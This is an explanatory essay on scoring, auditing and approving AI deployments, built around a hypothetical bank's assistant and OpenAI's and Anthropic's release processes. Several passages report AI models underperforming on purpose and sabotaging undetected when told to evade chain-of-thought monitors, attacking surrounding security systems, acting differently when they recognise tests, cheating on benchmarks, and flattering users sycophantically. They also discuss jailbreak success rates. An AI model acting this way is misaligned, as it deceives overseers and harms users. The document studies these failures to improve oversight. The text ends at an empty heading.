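Suppose 8.5% of jailbreaks get past Astra's refusals, and a separate monitor catches 90% of all jailbreaks. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the model's, 0.85% get past both. If the same prompts tend to get past both, the figure could be as high as 8.5%. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its monitors to make shared failures less likely.

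Even if each attempt had only a 0.85% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate of the chance of a cyberattack, because OpenAI's jailbreak tests are deliberately hard, a successful attack usually takes more than one answer, and OpenAI can ban an account long before its hundredth attempt. But it shows that a score of 91.5% could support either approval or rejection, depending on what the company assumes about attackers' persistence, shared failures and how much a single answer helps an attacker.

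The evidence on unauthorised actions was mixed. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in 93% of cases Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra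 could evade monitors, and it could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI responds that Astra is less inclined than its predecessor to break restrictions, so the company depends less on catching it when it does. That may be true, but then better behaviour is making up for weaker monitoring. A weighted sum allows the same trade-off and at least makes the weights visible. The evidence about behaviour and the evidence about monitoring are also connected, because a model that can control what its reasoning reveals might be able to hide that it has recognised a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

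The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public version of the report is a summary that omits details that could help attackers. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. In the bank's terms, this was approval with conditions, as OpenAI initially kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

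These ratings would be of little use to the bank if it were considering Astra as its assistant, because a model's ability to break into a browser is almost no guide to how often it recommends bonds to a pensioner. Some results in the system card are closer to the bank's concerns. For example, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one of OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material. But OpenAI wrote those attacks, and the bank would still have to test the model with its own prompts and software.

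### What OpenAI has changed since

In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin describes this as a rewrite. OpenAI gave no date, and when it released Astra two weeks later, it still used the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025.

OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is organised by stage of development. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it guards against misuse and misaligned behaviour. This approach suits a model like Astra better than a single decision before release, because a model that can break into other systems is already dangerous during testing.

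OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks differ in the risks they cover, so a claim that a model "passed OpenAI's framework" is unclear unless it specifies which one. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped the closely related category of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria for severe harm.

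### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally used levels too. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the corresponding safeguards, such as the security and deployment standards it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This design was attractive because Anthropic committed to the safeguards before it knew which model would reach a threshold or how much money a delay would cost.

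The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows how hard it was to specify the tests in advance. The first version required a safety margin so that a model could not pass a dangerous threshold between two rounds of testing. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, because it lacked techniques that could predict the margin with confidence. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required it to amend the text first.

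By early 2026, the verdicts were also becoming harder to reach. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It supplemented that judgement with a published report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work it was given.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made such reports central. Anthropic now publishes recurring Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models, and a roadmap of safety goals. In a Risk Report, Anthropic argues for an overall judgement about risk, taking safeguards into account. Under the earlier policy, it checked whether a model had crossed a set threshold, and the policy prescribed the response. Anthropic said it made the change mainly because it could not specify adequate evaluations years ahead and because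 one developer cannot limit the risk that all developers create together.

Experience with the earlier versions supports the point about evaluations. A company gains little safety by keeping a promise to use a test that no longer measures the danger. The point about other developers is weaker because, like the case for marginal thresholds, it applies to misuse, where a terrorist could switch to a competitor's model, but not to accidents with Anthropic's own models.

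Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's index listed it among the developers that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Version 3.1 of its policy, in April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. That does not answer the critics, because the company could always choose to pause. The earlier policy could require it to pause, which matters most when the company would rather go ahead.

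The new policy still has thresholds and numbers. Anthropic says the Risk Reports "quantify risk", so they differ from a numerical score only in degree. One remaining threshold concerns AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specifies that it means the rate at which capabilities improve. The choice could determine whether a model meets the threshold, because a shortage of computing power might keep overall progress from doubling even if researchers got twice as much done.

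Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.2 allowed the trust that oversees the company to request external review of Risk Reports, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 followed in July. Frequent revision lets a policy keep up with the models, but each Risk Report should then state which version it applies. Otherwise, a reader comparing two reports cannot tell whether the risk has changed or only the way the policy defines it.

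Google DeepMind combines capability thresholds with written safety arguments. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. OpenAI's process is similar, with a Capabilities Report followed by a Safeguards Report. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that developers' policies also tend to include attempts to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready. The Astra case shows that the effect of such conditions depends heavily on who decides whether the safeguards are ready.

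### Can a rare catastrophe have an honest score?

Someone who prefers levels and written arguments to a score could reason as follows:

1. AI-enabled catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure how often they happen.
2. Any probability must therefore come from expert judgement, and experts disagree widely.
3. People will treat a published probability as more precise than the judgement behind it.

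Therefore a developer should publish a level or an argument instead of a number.

Catastrophes are rare, but some of the steps towards them are common enough to measure. OpenAI cannot use past cases to estimate how often Astra would help to shut down a power grid, but it can measure how often the model refuses a jailbreak, how often it builds a working exploit and how quickly staff respond to an alarm. These figures leave gaps, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack, but they narrow the range of defensible estimates.

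Experts disagree widely, as the work of Murray and colleagues on cyberattacks showed. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 0.37%, but not to withhold a range such as 0.1% to 3%, which conveys the disagreement better than a single word does.

Describing risk in words avoids false precision, but words can be too vague. One director may take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both can vote for release without discovering that they disagree by a factor of a thousand.

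A decision to release a model also implies a number, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to the developer and its customers, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the developer counts other people's losses equally with its own gains, the release is justified only if it adds less than a 1% chance of catastrophe. A developer that calls the risk "low" and goes ahead has acted as if the chance were below 1%. If it stated that limit, others could object that it had undervalued the lives lost, or ask what evidence ruled out 2%. Those challenges are harder to make when the developer says only that the risk is "low".

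Checking a forecast against what happens is nearly useless for catastrophe itself, though defenders of numbers sometimes cite this check as an advantage. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten releases in a row would pass without one about 90% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, they would do so 99% of the time. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower figure.

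A developer can, however, check forecasts about the steps within months. Before a release, it could predict how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in the first 90 days, what share of the monitor's alarms will be false, and how long staff will take to stop an unauthorised action. If it predicted two jailbreaks and outsiders found ten, it would have reason to lower its confidence in the rest of the safety case and reconsider the release before anyone had caused a catastrophe.

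## What makes a score transparent and auditable

Outsiders can check a forecast about jailbreaks by waiting 90 days. To check model A's risk score of 1,364 before the bank deploys it, they need the records behind it. People often call such a score "transparent" or "auditable" as if the words meant the same thing, but a score can have some of these five properties and lack others:

- *Transparency*: people can see the inputs and the formula.
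- *Traceability*: each number leads back to its evidence. An auditor who doubts the 3.4% advice rate can find the 50 flagged answers behind it.
- *Reproducibility*: someone who repeats the work gets the same result.
- *Contestability*: someone who thinks the score is wrong can challenge it, and a successful challenge changes the score or the decision.
- *Auditability*: a person independent of the team that produced the score can check the other four.

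Suppose the bank had skipped its tests, and a manager had guessed that A would give improper advice 1% of the time. With 40,000 investment conversations a year and no disclosures, the risk score would be 400. If the bank published the guess and the formula, the score would be transparent and reproducible, but it would be less than a third of the figure that the tests support. Anyone who tried to trace the 1% would find only a manager's opinion. Some guesses are unavoidable, particularly in severity weights, but the record should label them as guesses and name the people who made them.

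Whether a score can be reproduced also depends on what someone repeats. Recalculating it from the stored answers should give exactly 1,364, but testing A again on 1,000 new investment prompts should give a different score because of sampling error. If A and the judge had not changed, the new run would usually produce about 31 to 69 flags, or scores of about 500 to 2,200. A second score of 2,000 would not show that anyone had made a mistake.

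### The audit trail for model A

Each premise behind the certificate needs its own evidence. The bank's record for A might look like this:

| Premise | What the record must hold | Entry for model A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The criteria capture the policy | Policy version, criteria, approved exceptions, clauses without tests | Both criteria in full; the policy owner's approval of the joint-account exception; 10 of 40 clauses untested |
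| 2. The tests estimate violation rates correctly | Model version, instructions and sampling settings; all prompts and answers; the judge's version and error rates | No disclosures in 1,000 privacy answers, on human reading; 50 flags in 1,000 investment answers; judge's sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98; advice rate 3.4% (0.2% to 5.9%) |
| 3. The bank has converted rates into risk correctly | Exposure and its source; severity weights, the reasons for them and who set them | 10,000 privacy and 40,000 investment conversations a year; a disclosure weight of 20, which includes the bank's own costs |
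| 4. The score hides no unacceptable failure | Formula, knock-outs, separate results, results for rejected models | Score of 1,364; A passes the disclosure knock-out; B's eight disclosures on file |
| 5. The threshold expresses a justified tolerance | Tolerance, threshold, reasons, dates, signatures | Ten disclosures a year, or a rate of 0.1%; signed after A's first 1,000 privacy tests; 2,000 clean tests still missing |
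| 6. The model behaves, and people use it, as in the tests | Live configuration, conditions, exceptions, expiry date | A random third of conversations only; advisers take nine in ten investment conversations; handover not yet tested |

Sampling settings control how random the model's output is. The model version must be an exact identifier, because a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different model. Software should fill in these fields automatically, since the lawyers and specialists who tried IBM's policy format largely ignored its version number.

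The record shows two weaknesses in the bank's case. The bank has not tested the handover to advisers, which its control of investment advice depends on. It also set its tolerance after seeing A's privacy results. The tolerance was strict enough to require 2,000 more tests, so the bank probably didn't choose it to help A, but an auditor should ask why the bank signed off on it so late.

An auditor with limited time should start with the evidence that affects the score most. For A, that is the calibration set of 100 violations and 200 acceptable answers, which the bank used to measure the judge's mistakes. The judge wrongly flagged four of the acceptable answers. If the auditor decides that two of those four were violations, the judge's specificity rises to 0.99, A's corrected advice rate rises to about 4.5%, and the risk score rises by almost a third, from 1,364 to about 1,790. The auditor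 could not find those two labels among the 300 if the bank had kept only its summary figures.

The bank also needs a procedure for challenging labels. It could let suppliers and its own compliance staff dispute any label within, say, 30 days, and have each dispute reviewed by someone who did not make the original decision. The supplier of model B could then contest the eight disclosures, but it would have to overturn all eight to avoid the knock-out.

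### Rules that a program can prove consistent

A scoring formula can itself contain mistakes. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turn the rules into a program and prove some facts about it. Their framework assesses the security of AI software projects in four steps:

1. An assessor inspects specified files and rates each security control, such as a limit on how many requests a user can send, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong).
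2. A program works out how strong each defence is. A defence is only as strong as its weakest mandatory control. If it also relies on controls that can substitute for one another, it is no stronger than the best of them.
3. The program rates the feasibility of each attack from 0 to 3, where higher is worse. If any core defence against an attack scores 0, the attack gets a 3.
4. The system's owner rates the impact of each attack, also from 0 to 3.

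The attacks and defences come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Huang and colleagues put the catalogue's version, the rating instructions and the rules into one signed, versioned file with a change log. Every assessment records the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if they do. A bank could store its criteria, weights and thresholds the same way.

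To check the rules, the team used a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample among all possible combinations of ratings. It ran 302 checks and found none. This proves four things about the rules:

- Every result stays between 0 and 3.
- Every combination of ratings produces a result.
- The program applies the rules in the declared order of priority.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

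The last property is worth requiring of any risk score. *AI Deployment Authorisation* fails a version of it, because its rule, taken literally, can reject a system for having too little risk.

The proof does not cover the ratings people enter into the program. Two assessors independently rated 15 controls in each of two projects. They gave the same rating 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41, and were within one step of each other in 29 of the 30 cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But in seven cases, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher rating, and a single 0 on a mandatory control can give an attack the worst feasibility rating. The team does not report what results the second assessor's ratings would have produced.

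The framework is meant to rely on inspectable evidence instead of narrative claims, but the evidence it permits for access control is a project's README file, security policy and documentation. A false sentence in the documentation could earn a good rating. The proof also cannot show which rules to adopt. When the team treated every control as mandatory, all five projects in its study got the worst possible total, 324, both before and after simulated security improvements. Under the original rules, the totals ranged from 198 to 324 before the improvements, and all five totals fell afterwards.

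### Logging every verdict

The framework's evidence consists of a few files per project, but a chatbot can produce thousands of answers a day. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the US retailer Lowe's that uses language models to judge about 50,000 chatbot records a day and has processed more than two million. The system stores each verdict with the customer's message, the chatbot's answer, the judge's name, the version of the judge's instructions, a hash of the settings and the time. If a verdict is missing or malformed, the system reruns the judge, up to three times, and logs the repeat. The system monitors chatbots already in use, but a bank could keep the same records for tests before deployment.

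These records make a score traceable but not necessarily accurate. The automatic checks confirm only that a score is present and within the permitted range, so a false answer with a truthfulness score of 5 out of 5 would pass. People also labelled 12,980 records, and the best judge achieved an F1 score of 0.93 against their labels when sorting conversations by intent and product. But Kumar M and colleagues don't report how well the judge agreed with people on helpfulness or truthfulness, the qualities closest to a conduct rule. Only one person labelled each record, so the team can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

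A score is difficult to reproduce exactly, even with good records. The system runs its judges with almost no randomness, but Kumar M and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's behaviour can still change when someone updates its weights or the software that runs it. Lowe's uses open models, which it can keep. A bank that rents its judge from a supplier may lose access to the version it used, so it should store every answer and verdict. An auditor could then have people mark the answers again, even if nobody could rerun the judge.

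### Developer, validator and internal auditor

Good records are of limited use if only people who want the model approved read them, so the bank should separate three jobs. The developers build the assistant and fix its faults. The validators, who work outside that team, design the tests and provide the effective challenge that US bank regulators expect. The internal auditors check whether both groups followed the bank's policy and whether the evidence supports the certificate, and report to the board. An auditor who helped choose the severity weights could not independently review them.

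Frontier developers have less of this structure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published in December 2025, found little evidence that anyone independently checked their governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. It compares three ways of staffing an internal audit:

- *In-house* auditors know the company and can work on its secure systems, but outsiders may feel that the company is marking its own homework. Auditors who come from the safety teams also need a cooling-off period before they review controls they helped design.
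- *Outside firms* look more independent, but the company has to send them sensitive information, and they may also want to sell it consulting services.
- *A mixed team* has an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive material inside the company.

The paper favours keeping an internal head of audit who can call on specialists. This is sensible, but specialists can't verify the company's answers to their questions if those answers are all they see. The paper's Equifax example shows the danger of relying on documents. The credit bureau had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. Auditors therefore need to interview staff and see logs, incident records and test results as well as policies.

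Auditing quickly enough is a harder problem. Annual audits are standard in other industries, but the computing power used to train frontier models doubles roughly every six months. The paper suggests annual reviews for governance, more frequent reviews for the areas of highest risk, and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical, so even a rapid review that started with the warning would have finished too late. Auditors would have needed to check OpenAI's approval process before it was needed, or to have the authority to delay the release. The paper reports no trial of its proposal at a developer.

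### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out how outsiders review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, including the ways such evaluations can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the choice.

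Reviewers see a private version of the report. Anthropic may remove material from this version only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks reviewers to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, where they disagree with it, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic may not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it handled the review.

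The main weakness is that Anthropic largely decides when this process is compulsory. It is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and if its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust judges that the redactions prevent public readers from assessing the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

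The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers may receive it up to a week later. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, reviewers can't block a decision, although their criticism could embarrass the company.

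Anthropic has obtained several reviews from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see exactly what the public version would leave out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have included more analysis in places.

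METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

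METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. Anthropic proposed changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An organisation that approves models on weak arguments may be right several times before it is badly wrong, and a review that checked only its conclusions would not reveal the problem.

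In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July. Such disagreements matter because compulsory review depends on whether Anthropic itself judges that a model has crossed a threshold.

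These reviews show that outsiders with access can find errors and publish them. But they all come from METR, so anything it tends to overlook could escape every review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent reviewer of an argument about whether Claude models are safe.

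### Reports on models used inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before anyone outside can test it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for reporting the risks of such use. California's and New York's laws require developers to report these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but leave them wide discretion over the contents. The EU's Code of Practice arguably covers internal use too.

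The proposed report considers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer assesses means, motive and opportunity. For example, a model might have the skills to sabotage its successor's training but show no inclination to, or have no access to the training code. The developer should send regulators a full update within 14 days if new evidence seriously undermines its safety case.

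Delaney and colleagues also set standards for the writing. A report should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and state its uncertainty. If it leaves out recommended evidence, it should explain why, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A technical annex should give the prompts, the scoring rules and the software around the model in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

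The bank could adopt most of this. Its certificate for A would have to state that the advice rate could be as high as 5.9% and that nobody has tested the handover to advisers. The proposal's test of acceptable risk is less suitable because it limits only the risk a model adds beyond that of publicly available systems, so it loosens as those systems become more dangerous.

### What to publish and what to withhold

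Publishing everything would make some of the evidence less reliable. If the bank published its test prompts, a supplier could train its model to answer those prompts correctly without making it any safer with real customers. Publishing the criteria carries much less risk, because a supplier that trains its model to follow the rule against investment advice across prompts in general has done what the bank wants.

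The bank can therefore publish its criteria and a few sample prompts but hold back the prompts that determine the score. Suppose the next version of A gives improper advice on 0.5% of the published prompts but still on 3.4% of the held-out ones. The supplier has probably corrected the model's answers to the published prompts without correcting the underlying behaviour. Even held-out prompts pass through the supplier's computers during a test, so the contract should forbid the supplier from storing them or training on them. The bank should also replace some of them before each round. If the bank publishes a hash of the prompt file before testing, an auditor who later receives the file can check it against the hash and confirm that the bank did not swap difficult prompts for easy ones.

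Trade secrets and dangerous details need different treatment. Anthropic removed text from its risk report on Mythos Preview if it could help people misuse the model, or if it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would benefit the public too little. It gave the full text to technical staff and an internal "Stress-Testing Team", promised it to some outside reviewers, and asked reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious employees only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description would help those employees get around them.

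A company could use the same reasons to hide an embarrassing result. One safeguard is to let an outsider report whether the missing text matters. Under METR's terms for the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

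Public readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer depend entirely on the company's word. This helps only if the company can't quietly replace a reviewer who publishes unfavourable findings. The bank could protect its reviewer by having the board, rather than the department that wants the assistant, appoint and dismiss them, and by publishing the reason for any dismissal.

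## Whether the score still holds after deployment

Every figure in model A's record describes how A behaved while the bank was testing it. Premise 6 is that the deployed model behaves, and people use it, as in the tests. It can fail in four ways:

- The model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.
- The supplier changes the model, or someone changes the safeguards around it.
- People start using the system for things that nobody tested.
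- Developers improve a model's test results more than its behaviour.

Changes to the model or its use make a correct score out of date. It is harder to notice when a model recognises the tests or has been optimised for them, because the score can then already be wrong on the day the bank signs the certificate.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases in one test, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had also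 found the model unusually suspicious and said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The 96% measures only suspicion, and a model that suspected a test just as often in real conversations might behave the same way in both. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing a change in behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

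Researchers can test whether a score is likely to hold after deployment by changing what the model knows about the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one sentence to the start of a task that tempted the model to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

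Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, such as meeting a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. That may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since peralice's sentence also hinted at the objective.

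The bank therefore cannot assume that recognising tests improves A's score, but it can calculate the worst case. Suppose A suspected a test in 96% of its 1,000 privacy tests, never suspects one with real customers, and never discloses data when it is suspicious. Only the other 40 tests would then be evidence about real use. The upper bound on A's disclosure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%, or 720 disclosures a year.

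That is a pessimistic assumption, and a question about a missing salary probably looks less like an alignment test than most of AISI's scenarios do. Still, the bank should remove obvious clues. The invented record for the customer's brother should look like every other record, and the tests should run through the same software as live conversations. If the bank can see A's reasoning, it should count how often the reasoning mentions being tested, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

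### Checking scores against real use

The direct way to test premise 6 is to predict a violation rate before release and measure it afterwards. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method for improving these predictions. The developer takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keeps the beginning of each one, and has the new model continue from there. The prompts are then as varied as real ones and make the test harder for the model to distinguish from real use.

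Outsiders have no access to such conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether public ones could be used instead. Researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A language model judged the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with their best estimates from production. Older public chats might miss failures that occur in current use. Because only the final reply was replaced, the test also could not capture failures that a model builds up over several turns, such as gradually talking a customer into selling her shares.

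There is little evidence that safety scores predict behaviour in use. These comparisons cover only five or six models each, and they come from a company that has the production data and also sells models. Hsu and Arnesen's result is a reason not to assume that a test rate will hold after deployment, but it doesn't give the bank a correction to apply to A.

The bank can collect its own evidence during the restricted launch. Model A handles a random third of conversations and passes nine in ten investment questions to advisers, so it receives about 1,300 investment questions a year. Suppose compliance staff read the first 200, about eight weeks' worth, and find 20 violations. The violation rate would be 10%, with an interval of 6.2% to 15.0%. That whole interval is above the bank's prediction of 3.4% and its upper limit of 5.9%.

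At that rate A would produce about 130 violations a year, well within the tolerance of 400. But the prediction was wrong, and the bank should find out why before it expands the service. A may have recognised the tests, or the handover may be sending A the most ambiguous questions. At full volume without the handover, a 10% rate would mean 4,000 violations a year.

### Optimising for the test

A model can raise its score by finding the answers to a test instead of solving the tasks. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of information that is hard to find on the web, the model sometimes identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task,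 the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating, so a single capability figure would have meant little.

A supplier can also inflate a score without cheating. Suppose the supplier trains ten versions of A, each with a true advice rate of 3.4%. It runs 1,000 investment prompts on every version and submits the one with the fewest violations. If the results vary independently, that version will show a rate of about 2.5% on average, although it is no better than the other nine. The bank would expect about 1,000 violations a year at full volume and get about 1,360. The bank can avoid this by testing the version it receives on new prompts and ignoring the result the supplier used to choose it.

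An unreliable score is hardest to detect when developers use the same signal to train and test the model. The model learns to produce whatever the test rewards, so a good result is no longer independent evidence. This contributed to one of the best-documented failures of a release process.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's approval process.

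OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety evaluations that checked for harmful answers. Experts had also spent time talking to the model, and a small group of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

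Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the model because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The approval rules had two gaps. First, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not reached the people who approved releases. In the bank's terms, a clause of the policy had no criterion, so premise 1 was false.

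Second, the evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so a bad result on either did not necessarily block a release.

The A/B test was also weak because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a training signal. Users tend to reward agreement, so a model trained to win their approval could be expected to do well on this measure whether or not it served them better. OpenAI had also tested each training change separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

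None of this required GPT-4o to recognise that it was being tested. The experts had already encountered the behaviour, but the process gave their unease little weight. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

That promise is right, but an unexplained veto would be hard to audit. If a tester feels uneasy about A, the bank could give them a week to collect examples and draft a criterion, and postpone approval until someone has tested the criterion. If the tester can't find any examples, the record should still include the objection.

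### What the ratings missed in summer 2026

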